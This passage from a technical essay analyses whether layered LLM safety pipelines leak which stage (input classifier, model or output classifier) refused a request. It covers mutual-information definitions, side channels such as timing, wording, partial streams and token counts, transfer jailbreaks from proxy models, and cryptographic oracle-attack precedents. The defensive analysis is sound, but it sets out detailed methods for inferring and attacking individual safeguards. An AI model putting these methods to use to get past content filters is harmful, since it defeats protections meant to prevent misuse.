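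Whether to reveal which stage refused is harder to decide, because honest users and attackers both want that information to work out what to change before they try again. Anthropic tells users who return to Fable 5 after a switch that editing the earlier message often helps, and that advice works for an attacker too.

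## Inseparable access: only the final result is visible

Under inseparable access, a successful request returns an answer, and an unsuccessful one returns a refusal that looks the same whichever stage caused it. In McKenzie and colleagues' scheme, this is the most restrictive case for an attacker. They expect developers to find it hard to achieve, because attackers have often found unintended signals, such as timing differences in encryption software, in supposedly closed systems.

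### An exact definition

Take one particular request that the pipeline refuses. Let $S$ be the stage that refused it, and let $O$ be everything the attacker can observe about the refusal, including its wording, any error code, its timing and its cost. Cost belongs on the list because, as Anthropic tells users of Opus 5, a customer whose answer is cut off midway still pays for the part that Claude had written. Access is inseparable if each possible observation is equally likely whichever stage refused:

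$$
P(O=o \mid S=s,\ \text{refused}) = P(O=o \mid \text{refused}) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } o.
$$

An equivalent condition is that the mutual information between $S$ and $O$ is zero:

$$
I(S;O \mid \text{refused}) = H(S \mid \text{refused}) - H(S \mid O,\ \text{refused}) = 0.
$$

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty, written $H$, is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For example, the suit of a card drawn from a shuffled pack has two bits of uncertainty, because there are four equally likely suits. Learning the card's colour leaves two possible suits, or one bit of uncertainty, so the colour carries one bit of information about the suit.

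Security researchers use the same quantity to measure leaks. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) estimates it between a secret and whatever an attacker can observe. Here the secret is which stage objected. The condition "refused" is necessary because a successful request always reveals that no stage objected.

The probabilities describe what the attacker doesn't know about one request, so pooling different requests would give misleading results. For example, suppose refusals mention the subject of the request, and the input classifier catches most requests about poisons. The word "poison" in a refusal will then be correlated with the input classifier having blocked the request, but the attacker chose the subject and learns nothing from seeing it repeated.

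### How many bits a refusal gives away

If the input classifier, the model and the output classifier are equally likely to have refused, the attacker's uncertainty about which one did is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. Both classifiers return one fixed sentence, while the model's refusals vary in wording.

If the refusal is in the model's own words, the attacker knows that the model refused, and no uncertainty remains. If it is the fixed sentence, either filter could have caused it, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The fixed sentence appears two-thirds of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits. The attacker has learned the other 0.918 bits.

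| What refusals look like | Attacker gains | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every stage | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |
| One sentence for both filters, varied words from the model | 0.918 bits | 0.667 bits |
| Different for each stage | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |

Another way to get 0.918 is to sort the stages into groups that the attacker cannot tell apart. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) defines a program's leakage as the entropy, or uncertainty, of such a grouping. The two filters form a group with probability 2/3 and the model forms one with probability 1/3, which gives

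$$
-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.918.
$$

Real stages are unlikely to refuse equally often. If the input classifier caused 90% of refusals and the other two stages 5% each, the attacker would start with only 0.569 bits of uncertainty about which stage refused. Even with identical refusals, guessing "input classifier" would be right nine times in ten. Under inseparable access, the attacker learns nothing from a refusal about which stage produced it, but can still guess from the request itself. Someone who asks bluntly for something prohibited can reasonably assume that the input classifier caught it.

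### Small leaks and single guesses

Zero mutual information is a clear standard, but small positive values are harder to interpret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information is an average, so it is better suited to a channel that is used many times than to an attacker who sees only one or a few outputs. Suppose a fault reveals the stage in one refusal out of a hundred and nothing in the others. In the example with three equally likely stages, the average leak is 0.016 bits, yet an attacker who receives the faulty refusal knows the stage for certain.

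A weak signal in every refusal can also add up. Suppose one of two equally likely stages refused a request, and a signal in the refusal points to the right one 60% of the time. Each refusal carries about 0.03 bits of information about which stage refused. If the same stage refuses every time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 repeats of the request would identify it about 98% of the time. A developer who reports a low leak per refusal therefore also needs to report how many refusals an attacker can collect.

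Min-entropy leakage is a different measure, for an attacker who gets only one guess at the secret. In the example with the fixed sentence, the chance of guessing correctly rises from one in three to two in three. This doubling counts as one bit, slightly more than the 0.918 bits of mutual information. Mutual information seems to fit better here because attackers can usually test a guess by trying again. It is also the stricter test for a definition, because it is zero only when the observation and the stage are independent.

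The formula is incomplete because it covers only refusals. Azure's annotations also rate prompts that pass, so a service that returned them could make all its refusals identical and still show how close an accepted prompt came to being blocked. A similar problem can arise in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In a version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the second and never refused anything itself. It therefore could not be the value of $S$, but an attacker would still benefit from knowing that it had flagged an accepted request. Full inseparability requires that accepted requests also reveal nothing about the stages except that all of them let the request through.

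### Black boxes that name their stages

A black-box pipeline can hide its scores and weights but still reveal which stage refused, so black-box access is not necessarily inseparable. The policy category that Anthropic attaches to refusals can reveal part of this. If the category appears on every classifier block and on none of the model's own refusals, an attacker can use it to distinguish the filters from the model, as they could with the fixed sentence.

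Some researchers also study attackers with even less access than inseparable access gives. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses "no-box" for an attacker who gets no feedback from the target while preparing the attack, not even a refusal. An attacker with inseparable access can at least send requests and see whether they work.

### Secret designs and Kerckhoffs's principle

Hiding the stage may seem to violate Kerckhoffs's principle, the 19th-century rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a system that depends on a secret design fails when that design leaks. Some designers of language model safeguards follow the same rule. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which proposes checks on a model's internal activity while it runs, assumes that the attacker is a user who knows how the defence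 works.

Inseparable access is compatible with this principle. A developer could publish the number of stages, their order and the exact wording of the shared refusal, and access would remain inseparable as long as nothing about an individual refusal depended on the stage that caused it. A developer could also keep the whole design secret but offer an API that returns the name of the stage behind each refusal.

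An attacker who had the weights and thresholds of every stage, however, could run a copy of the system and see which stage blocked a request, even if all the refusals looked the same. The weights and thresholds therefore have to be kept secret, like a cryptographic key.

A classifier's weights work poorly as a secret key. A cipher's key is random and easy to replace, and an almost correct key is normally useless. Replacing a classifier's weights requires retraining it, and an attacker with a similar classifier may already have much of what the secrecy was supposed to protect. A developer who relies on inseparable access should therefore assume that the attacker knows the design and has an imperfect copy of the filters.

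### Pipelines that strain the definition

The definition is less useful for a pipeline with a single filter. In the exchange-only design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, one classifier reads the request and then checks the answer as the model writes it. Only the classifier and the model can refuse, so the pipeline can hide at most one bit, which is which of the two refused. A fixed rejection sentence from the classifier reveals that bit if the model words its own refusals differently.

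If the model never refuses, the classifier causes every refusal. The mutual information is then zero, so access is technically inseparable, but the attacker knows which stage blocked the request. To catch such cases, a developer should also report the uncertainty that remains after a refusal, $H(S \mid O,\ \text{refused})$, which is zero here too.

The exchange-only design had less to hide from attackers, but it was not weaker in testing. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions) in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries against an older system with separate input and output classifiers. The counts are small and the two systems guarded different Claude models. Even so, a developer would need a better reason to add a second filter than hiding which filter blocked an attack.

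The attacker also may not be able to recognise a refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training method, introduced with GPT-5, that aims to give as much help as safety allows. A question about the energy needed to ignite a firework could come from someone organising a display or someone building a bomb. A model trained this way might explain the general principle and leave out the details. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reports that the remaining safety failures were less severe with this method than with training to refuse.

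Such an answer is a failure for an attacker who wanted the details, even though nothing was refused. The definition covers this case if "refused" is taken to mean "did not give the attacker what they wanted", which is how McKenzie and colleagues already judge success. Access is then inseparable only if a filter's block also looks like a bland answer. If the model writes bland answers while the filters return an error, the attacker can tell from the error that a filter blocked the request.

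If every stage produced bland answers, attackers would find it harder to tell when they had succeeded, especially if they lacked the expertise to check the answer. Honest users would have the same problem, and researchers objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard for this reason.

Account suspension is easier to fit in, provided that $O$ includes what happens to the account later. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a defender may audit queries and deny service to clients identified as adversarial. If all refusals count equally towards suspension, a suspension reveals nothing about the stages. If only classifier blocks count and an account is still active after fifty refusals, the model probably produced most of them. Suspension protects mainly by limiting the number of attempts, which works whether or not the pipeline hides its stages.

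### What the attacker can still learn from the target

An attacker with inseparable access still learns whether the whole request succeeded. A pipeline can hardly hide this, because honest users need to know whether they got an answer. But when successes are rare, each attempt reveals little on average. Its outcome provides 0.081 bits of information if one attempt in a hundred works, and 0.011 bits if one in a thousand does.

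The outcome may also change when the attacker repeats a request, because a model's answers to the same request can differ. The arithmetic behind a score can also vary slightly with the other requests a server is processing, as *Language Model Security Modules* notes. This can change a decision very close to the threshold. One failure is therefore weak evidence that a request will always fail.

Uniform refusals can hide which stage blocked a request, but an attacker can still learn something about the filters from the pattern of successes and failures over many requests. Working from the outside, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified hidden guardrails in AI applications (*Peering Behind the Shield*), and Yao and colleagues approximated the decisions of commercial systems' guardrails.

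### Transfer from a proxy pipeline

The attacker can also develop an attack on a proxy pipeline and then try it on the real system. If it succeeds there, the attack has transferred. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, an attack prepared this way succeeded on 33% of the test requests. However, the researchers saved time by checking candidate attacks against the target's components individually, which strict inseparable access would not allow.

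Tan and colleagues measure transfer as the share of prepared attacks that work on both systems. Let each judge return 1 if attack $x_i$ obtains a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. For $N$ attacks, the transfer success rate is

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Judge}_{\text{source}}(x_i)\,\text{Judge}_{\text{target}}(x_i).
$$

Suppose an attacker prepares 100 attacks, of which 40 work on the proxy and 12 of those also work on the target. The transfer success rate is 12%. But the attacker can discard the 60 failures before contacting the target, so 30% of the attacks sent would succeed. A defender should use the 30% figure when estimating what a prepared attacker could do.

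Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks are more likely to transfer between models that process text in similar ways. They compared 20 open-weight models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each one, the 100 others that a model represented most similarly internally. Two models counted as similar if these sets overlapped a lot. They used harmless prompts so that the measure would not depend on how the models refuse.

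No highly similar pair of models showed weak jailbreak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so using an unusual model does not guarantee protection. Jailbreaks probably transfer between similar models because they exploit flaws in how a model represents text, and models with similar representations share many of these flaws.

Similar training data can produce similar representations. When Angell and colleagues trained one model on another's answers to harmless questions, the two models became more alike and jailbreaks transferred better between them. This training used only harmless answers, so an attacker can build a closer stand-in even for a target that refuses every harmful request.

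A shared base model has a similar effect. Developers often fine-tune a publicly released model, meaning they train it further on their own data. This changes the weights but usually preserves much of how the model represents text, so the base model's weaknesses can survive. Tan and colleagues compared jailbreaks prepared on several public models and found that they transferred best to models fine-tuned from the same base. The attacker could prepare these jailbreaks without access to the fine-tuned model or its private training data.

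The same reasoning should apply to filters, many of which are fine-tuned language models. If a company fine-tunes a public guard model on private examples, it can keep the resulting weights secret, but attackers can still download the original model. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers from Claude Haiku models, whose weights Anthropic has not released, so an attacker would have to use a less similar model as a substitute. The evidence for filters is less direct, though, because Angell's and Tan's groups tested transfer between models that write answers.

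An attack also has to get past every stage of the target at once. If it had an independent 50% chance of getting past each of two filters, it would get past both 25% of the time, before counting the model's own refusals. Filters built on the same base model would probably fail together more often than that.

Even between single models, transfer is highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training, according to Angell and colleagues. But it can work across large differences in size. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a jailbreak that worked on both a 70-billion-parameter model and one more than 500 times smaller. The paper examines whether defenders could use this too, since a jailbreak's success on a small model might provide a warning before the large one answers.

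## How refusal style and response time reveal the component

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as response time, that reveals something about what happened inside a system. A developer can remove any mention of the blocking stage from error codes and still leave side channels, because the stages do different kinds and amounts of work. An attacker who can detect those differences has semi-separable access to a pipeline that its developer meant to be inseparable. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that an attacker could use side channels across successive queries to infer which component blocked a request to GPT-5.

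The table shows how the main signals differ in a pipeline that runs its stages in order, streams the answer to the user and does not disguise blocks.

| Signal | Input classifier blocks | Model refuses | Output classifier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the refusal | Fixed | Varies | Fixed |
| Time until the refusal ends | Shortest | Time to write a short refusal | Time to write the answer up to the block |
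| Part of an answer shown first | No | Rarely | Often |
| Output tokens counted | None | Few | Everything written before the block |

An attacker can use a refusal's wording to tell whether it came from the model or a filter, and the other signals to tell which filter it came from. In the earlier example, both filters returned the same sentence, so the wording did not reveal which one had refused. A clear difference in response time would reveal it, and the attacker would then know as much as if the API had named the stage.

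### Wording

A classifier produces a score, so the refusal a user reads after a block must come from elsewhere, most simply from a sentence the developer wrote in advance. A model writes its own refusal one token at a time, usually with some randomness, so the wording can vary when the same request is repeated.

The model's refusal also tends to reflect the details of the request. Someone who asks in Spanish how to open a neighbour's lock may get a refusal in Spanish that suggests calling a locksmith. A generic, prewritten refusal would not mention locks, so a single refusal of this kind is good evidence that the request reached the model.

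Identical refusals are weaker evidence, because a model can repeat itself by chance. If the model's most common wording makes up 20% of its refusals, three refusals in a row would match at most 4% of the time, whereas a filter's fixed sentence would match every time. An attacker who sees three identical refusals can therefore be fairly confident that a filter is responsible, but this takes three queries.

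A model's refusals can look as fixed as a filter's, because some models have a stock refusal and some services run them with no randomness. Caching can have the same effect. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes caches that reuse an old reply, without running the model, when a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one.

Developers can also make the leak worse by accident. If one team writes "this request cannot be processed" for the input filter and another writes "this response is unavailable" for the output filter, an attacker can tell from the wording alone whether the input filter, the model or the output filter refused.

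### Response time

When an input classifier blocks a request, the refusal comes back sooner because the pipeline doesn't have to write an answer. This saves a lot of work, since filters tend to take less compute than the model. McKenzie and colleagues kept every filter in their pipelines smaller than the model it guarded, and they expect most developers to do the same to limit delay and cost.

A model's total response time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it produces, according to the review of earlier work in *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025). An output classifier that waits for the complete answer therefore blocks after the longest delay, while the model's own refusal takes only as long as generating a sentence or two.

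This order of response times can change. A classifier that scores the answer as the model writes it may stop the answer after a few words, about as quickly as the model would have refused. A model that reasons at length before replying may take longer to refuse a hard question than to answer an easy one. Response time is therefore most reliable for recognising an input block, because the model doesn't run at all.

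*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much time an early block can save. It presents a defence for teams of AI agents in which one model plans the work, others carry it out and another writes the final answer. Checks between the models compare each text with a list of known attack phrases. If the check on the user's request blocks it, the system returns a fixed refusal without calling a model. If the request passes but nothing the agents produce survives the later checks, the system returns a fixed refusal only after running the planner, the workers and a verifier that judges each output five times. A user who received the same sentence in both cases could still notice the difference in delay.

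With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the checks blocked 26 of 30 direct attacks and made runs containing an attack 4.31 times faster on average. With Llama-3.1-8B, another small open-weight model, they blocked 25 of 30 and made those runs 3.05 times faster. These averages include runs that no check stopped, so blocked runs were probably even faster. But Hossain and colleagues set out to measure saved computation, not whether an outsider could sort refusals by their timing. Their system also calls several models per request, so a chatbot with one model might show a smaller difference.

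### A timing example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusals take an average of 0.2 seconds from the input classifier and 3 seconds from the output classifier, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The averages are then 5.6 standard deviations apart. An attacker who attributes refusals faster than 1.6 seconds to the input classifier, and slower ones to the output classifier, would be right about 99.7% of the time from a single refusal. This figure assumes that delays are normally distributed, which is only an approximation because delays can't be negative.

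Now suppose the developer delays early refusals until they average 2.95 seconds, which leaves a gap of 50 milliseconds. The same method would be right only 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The attacker has to compare averages over many refusals instead. If $\sigma$ is the spread and the attacker collects $n$ refusals of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

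$$
\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{which for } n = 800 \text{ is } 500 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{800}} = 25 \text{ milliseconds.}
$$

With 800 refusals of each kind, the gap is therefore twice the standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. A gap of $\Delta$ requires $n = 8(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ refusals of each kind, so halving the gap quadruples the number required.

| Remaining gap | Refusals of each kind |
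|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 8 |
| 50 milliseconds | 800 |
| 10 milliseconds | 20,000 |
| 1 millisecond | 2,000,000 |

With 800 refusals of each kind, the difference would be about two standard errors, and a conventional statistical test would detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the attacker would need about 1,570 of each.

This comparison also shows only that two groups of refusals differ. An attacker usually wants to know which stage blocked one particular request, and has to repeat that request to find out. Even an attacker who already knew both averages exactly would need about 1,600 repeats to get the answer right 98% of the time. Testing ten wordings would take 16,000 blocked requests. McKenzie and colleagues' automated search relied on many thousands of such answers, so a gap this small would make it impractical if timing were its only source of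 information.

Noise therefore forces an attacker to send more flagged queries, but it does not remove the leak. With a 50-millisecond gap, each refusal still reveals about 0.002 bits about which of the two filters acted, and strict inseparability requires zero. How much the noise helps depends on what the developer does with flagged queries. Diagnosing one request would take dozens of accounts if the developer suspends accounts after fifty blocked requests, but only time and money if nobody counts them.

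Real measurements can be harder to use than the formula implies because they are not independent. A busy server slows every request it handles at the time, so collecting more refusals in the same hour does not average out the delay. Repeating a request can also change its timing, since a service that caches earlier work may answer the repeats sooner. In PortSwigger's *New hacking technique overcomes ‘network jitter’ issue*, the security researcher Tom Van Goethem says that smaller differences take more requests and that "at some point it becomes infeasible".

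Developers should not expect the internet connection to supply enough noise, though. Crosby, Riedi and Wallach detected a 30-microsecond difference in processing time over the internet with 1,000 measurements in 2009, according to slides from a congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association. The gap in the example is more than 1,600 times as large. In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues later used concurrent requests to get around network delays altogether. Any protective variation would have to come from the pipeline itself, mainly from how long the model takes to write.

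### Interrupted answers, token counts and charges

As with Claude's API, an answer that stops midway rules out an input classifier that runs before the model. The model is also an unlikely cause, because if it changed course partway through an answer, it would normally write that it was doing so instead of breaking off mid-sentence. Apart from technical faults and length limits, this leaves a filter that checks the answer. The inference fails if the developer saves time by running the input classifier while the model is writing, because the classifier's decision may then come after the first words.

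The point where the answer stops can reveal both the stage that stopped it and roughly what triggered the streaming classifier, because the last visible words are close to whatever pushed the classifier's score over the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that users may see the beginnings of harmful answers and could assemble much of a full answer from several attempts.

They expect streaming to hinder attackers as well. The classifier reads the harmful text before any later text that might mislead it, so they believe their own transfer attack would fail. They did not test a streaming classifier, so both effects are predictions. But developers who give up streaming to hide the stage could lose an obstacle to attacks.

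Some interfaces might show a complete answer, then withdraw it when a slower check flags it. This reveals the same stage as an interrupted answer does, but is worse for the developer because the user may have read or saved the text before it disappeared.

Token counts can reveal which stage blocked a request even when the user sees no part of the answer. Providers commonly charge by the token and report the count so that customers can check their bills. The model produces no output tokens if the input classifier blocks the request, but it may have written hundreds by the time the output classifier blocks the answer. A customer who receives an empty reply and a count of 640 output tokens knows that the model wrote something and the pipeline discarded it. A usage allowance that shrinks with every generated token would reveal the same thing less precisely.

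Token counts are a stronger signal than response times because they have no random delay to average out. One exact count can reveal what would take thousands of timing measurements, so evening out response times achieves very little if the developer still reports the true count.

Charges reveal less if they don't depend on how much computation a request used. For example, Anthropic charges for some requests blocked before any output, so a charge alone does not prove that Claude wrote an answer. If a provider waived the charge for every refused request, the bill would not show the stage at which a request was refused, but the provider would have to pay for the discarded answers.

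### Lessons from cryptography

Cryptographers discovered that a server can be dangerous if it reveals which check a message failed. In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998), Bleichenbacher studied servers that decrypt a message and then check whether the result has the required format. An attacker who has intercepted someone else's encrypted message can send the server altered versions of it. The server reveals only one bit per attempt, whether the version passed the format check, and need not release any decrypted text. Each version that passes narrows the range of possible originals, until only one is left. In tests, this took between 300,000 and 2 million altered messages.

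Adding a second check does not help if the attacker can tell which check failed. Bleichenbacher warned against returning one error for a badly formatted message and another for a message with a bad signature. He also pointed out that response time can reveal which check failed, whatever the error text. A server that rejects badly formatted messages immediately, and verifies signatures only on the rest, takes longer to respond to correctly formatted ones. Bleichenbacher considered this leak much easier to measure than the one in an earlier timing attack, because it comes from skipping a whole operation rather than from tiny variations within one. An LLM pipeline that skips the model when an early check blocks a request is very similar.

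Developers had not handled this consistently. Hal Finney tested three servers for Bleichenbacher. One checked only the format, and another made further checks but returned different alerts for different failures. Only the third made all the checks without leaking information through its alerts.

Four years later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* reported a similar weakness in another common form of encryption. The attacker needed far fewer queries, about 1,024 on average for each eight-byte block. TLS 1.0, a version of the protocol that secures web traffic, used separate errors for bad padding (filler that gives a message the right length) and a failed integrity check. The older SSL 3.0 used the same error for both, but Vaudenay called it "debatable" whether this stopped an attacker from telling them apart.

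Vaudenay was right to doubt that making the error messages identical would be enough. In February 2003 OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, changed its code to perform the integrity check even after the padding check had failed, so that both failures would take nearly the same time. Not replying at all may not be enough either. Vaudenay considered servers that discard a bad message and only log it, and thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could learn something from the lack of activity.

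TLS also limited the damage by ending the session after a padding error. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle", because the attacker can keep asking only until the first wrong guess. Suspending a chatbot account after a blocked request would work similarly but protect less. A new TLS session uses new keys, so what the attacker learned about the old ones is of little use, whereas what they learned about a chatbot's filters still applies when they open a new account. Setting up new sessions strained mobile phones' limited processors, so the version of the protocol for phones often let sessions continue after an error, which gave attackers more attempts.

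Timing attacks mostly targeted weak devices such as smartcards until 2003, when Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, extracted private keys from a web server over a local network. Their attack measured the server's response time rather than which check a message had failed, so it is a less direct precedent than Bleichenbacher's. But it showed that an attacker can measure timing differences from another machine.

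A machine-learning system's filters can leak information even if the attacker doesn't measure response times. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied filters that stop a model from reproducing its training data word for word. When such a filter blocks a passage, the block confirms that the passage was in the training data. They used this leak to find the exact cut-off date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and to extract private keys from the training set of a public language model. Filters that combine many users' queries to detect attacks can also reveal what other users have asked.

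Debenedetti and colleagues compare these leaks to those from error messages in encryption. Their attackers wanted private data, not to learn which stage refused a request, but in both cases the leak comes from a component that the developer added for protection. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Debenedetti and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which filters the system uses.

### Where the comparison breaks down

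A cryptographic check is exact, in that a decrypted message either has the right format or does not. Each accepted message rules out definite values of the secret, so an attacker can recover a complete message from a million one-bit answers. When a classifier accepts one wording of a request, the attacker gets only statistical evidence that it will accept similar wordings and cannot calculate which. Two sentences that mean the same thing to a person can score very differently, and the attacker may still have only a vague idea of what the filter accepts after any number of queries.

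A pipeline's stage label is also much less valuable than a key. An attacker who knows that the output classifier blocked an answer still has to find a request that gets past it, and may not be able to. But the attacker can use the first label to decide what to change next, whereas Bleichenbacher's attacker had to collect hundreds of thousands of answers before reading the message.

The strongest cryptographic remedies have no real equivalent for chatbots. Bleichenbacher recommended encryption in which nobody can produce a valid message without already knowing its content, and Vaudenay recommended checking a message's authenticity before its padding. Altered messages then fail before they can reveal anything about the secret. A chatbot has to accept new text from anyone, and an attacker's wording is as authentic as anyone else's. Developers can therefore only try to hide which stage refused,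 as OpenSSL did when it made its response times more uniform.

Hiding which component refused a request also inconveniences honest users more in a chatbot than in an encrypted connection. Properly written software rarely sends a badly formatted message, so a uniform error affects few honest users of an encrypted connection. Honest chatbot users are refused regularly and may need to know why.

### Leaks to other observers

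Language model services have other side channels that reveal information about one user to someone else. McDonald and Bar Or studied an eavesdropper who can record encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or another person on a café's Wi-Fi. Encryption hides the words of a streamed answer, but not the size and timing of its packets, which the eavesdropper uses to guess the conversation's topic.

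McDonald and Bar Or sent 28 commercial models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the traffic. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the right conversations without false alarms. The researchers also estimated that, if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could still identify 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models.

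The eavesdropper wants to find out what the user asked. An attacker testing a pipeline wrote the request and can read the reply, so encryption hides nothing from them. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against the eavesdropper: adding random padding, sending tokens in groups and inserting extra packets. Each reduced the eavesdropper's success without eliminating it. Padding the packets would not hide a fixed refusal from an attacker who receives it as the user.

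Shared caches leak information between users of the same service. A server may save work by keeping the results of processing the start of one prompt and reusing them for another prompt that starts the same way, so the second request returns sooner. Song and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this speed-up to work out other people's prompts, including the hidden system prompts that companies write for their applications. In their tests, the attack recovered system prompts with 89% accuracy, using an average of 111 queries per token.

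Cache timing reveals the content of earlier prompts, not which stage refused a request. It can still help someone misuse an application, because the system prompt may contain the application's safety rules. The same experiments also show that repeated attempts reduce the effect of noise. When Song and colleagues tried to detect whether another user had made a similar request, they were right 81.4% of the time with one attempt and 95.4% with five.

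## Why isolating components makes the pipeline harder to defend

An attacker who knows which stage refused a request can work on the stages one at a time. Getting past the pipeline then costs roughly the sum of what each stage costs alone. Without that knowledge, a single attempt has to get past every stage at once, and the costs multiply. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Each stage stops most attempts.
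2. The attacker learns which stage stopped an attempt.
3. Whatever got past one stage can be reused in later attempts.
4. Pieces that work separately still work when combined.

Suppose one candidate in 100 gets past each of three stages, and the stages fail independently (all numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named). An attacker who sees only success or failure needs a candidate that passes all three, which takes on average

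$$
\frac{1}{p_1p_2p_3} = 100 \times 100 \times 100 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tries.}
$$

An attacker who knows the stage needs about 100 tries to find something that passes the input classifier. They keep it and spend another 100 or so on the model, then another 100 on the output classifier:

$$
\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}+\frac{1}{p_3} = 300 \text{ tries.}
$$

If the developer closes an account after 20 flagged queries, the blind search uses up 50,000 accounts and the staged search uses up 15. One person could plausibly open 15 accounts, but 50,000 would take a large criminal operation.

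Averages don't show how often an attacker succeeds early by luck, which matters when there are many attackers. Someone who gives up after 300 tries has a 58% chance of success with the staged search and a 0.03% chance with the blind one. But if 1,000 people each make 300 blind tries, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 26%. Hiding the stages therefore protects much better against a single attacker than against a large group that shares its results.

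### A safe and a router

The same arithmetic appears in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), an essay on why complicated systems tend to consist of simpler parts. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs 500. The safe fully satisfies the premises about feedback and reuse, because the burglar can hear when a dial is right and that dial "does not need to be touched again".

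Many home Wi-Fi routers failed in this way in 2011. They let a new device join the network with an eight-digit PIN. According to CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the router's error messages revealed whether the first half of a wrong PIN was correct. The last digit was a checksum that anyone could calculate from the others. An attacker therefore had to find four digits and then three, which took at most 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 attempts. Without the error messages, an attacker who used the checksum would still have needed up to 10 million attempts.

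Many of the routers also had no limit on wrong guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, locked its routers for five minutes after five failures, and its own test found that an exhaustive search would take about 189 hours, or eight days. The search was that short because the error messages revealed which half of the PIN was wrong. Without that leak, an attacker would have had to search 10 million PINs, which would take nearly 20 years at the same rate, and the lockout would have been ample protection.

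### How much the attacker needs to know

Hiding which stage stopped a request only some of the time may achieve almost nothing. In an earlier example, both filters returned the same fixed sentence while the model's own refusals varied. Nearly every early attempt would end in the fixed sentence, and the attacker could not be sure which filter sent it. But a refusal in the model's own words shows that the request passed the input classifier. If the attacker keeps what got past that classifier, later fixed sentences can only come from the output classifier, after the model has complied. The search takes about 301 tries on average, one more than with full feedback.

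But if two neighbouring stages look alike, the attacker has to get past both in one attempt before seeing any change. When the input classifier and the model refuse in the same way, this takes about 10,000 tries.

| Refusals that look the same | Average tries |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Input and output classifiers | 301 |
| Input classifier and model | 10,100 |
| Model and output classifier | 10,100 |
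| All three | 1,000,000 |

When the three stages are equally likely to refuse, each of the pairs in the table leaks the same 0.918 bits per refusal. Mutual information is therefore a good test of whether a pipeline leaks, but a poor measure of how much a leak harms the defender. The table also supports McKenzie and colleagues' advice to make a classifier's block look like a refusal from the model. Giving both filters the same error message is easier, but on these assumptions it does little to protect the pipeline.

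Separable access leads to the same sum, since the attacker again works on one stage at a time, but some of the tries can happen away from the developer's servers. If the attacker can test both filters elsewhere, only the 100 or so tries against the model reach those servers, and the developer closes 5 accounts instead of 15.

### When the sum no longer holds

Hiding which stage blocked a request helps little if the stages are weak. If half of all candidates get past each of three stages, an attacker needs 8 tries on average without knowing which stage refused, and 6 if they can attack the stages one at a time. Many open-weight guards have pass rates closer to one half than to one in 100, at least against the persuasive rephrasing that got 77% of requests past Llama Guard 3. A developer with filters this weak should replace them before trying to hide which stage refused.

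The attacker's advantage depends on reusing pieces that have already worked. If a piece that passed the input classifier once gave no advantage in the next attempt, every attempt would have to pass all three stages afresh. The attacker would again need about a million tries, even knowing which stage had failed each time. Simon illustrates this with two watchmakers who are constantly interrupted. One builds in small units that stay together when he puts them down, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart each time. If the chance of interruption is 1% for each part added, the second watchmaker takes thousands of times as long to finish.

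Pipelines fall somewhere between the two watchmakers, because a piece that passed once may fail when the text around it changes. Let $r$ be the chance that it passes again in a new combination. The staged search then takes

$$
\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{r\,p_2}+\frac{1}{r^2p_3} \text{ tries.}
$$

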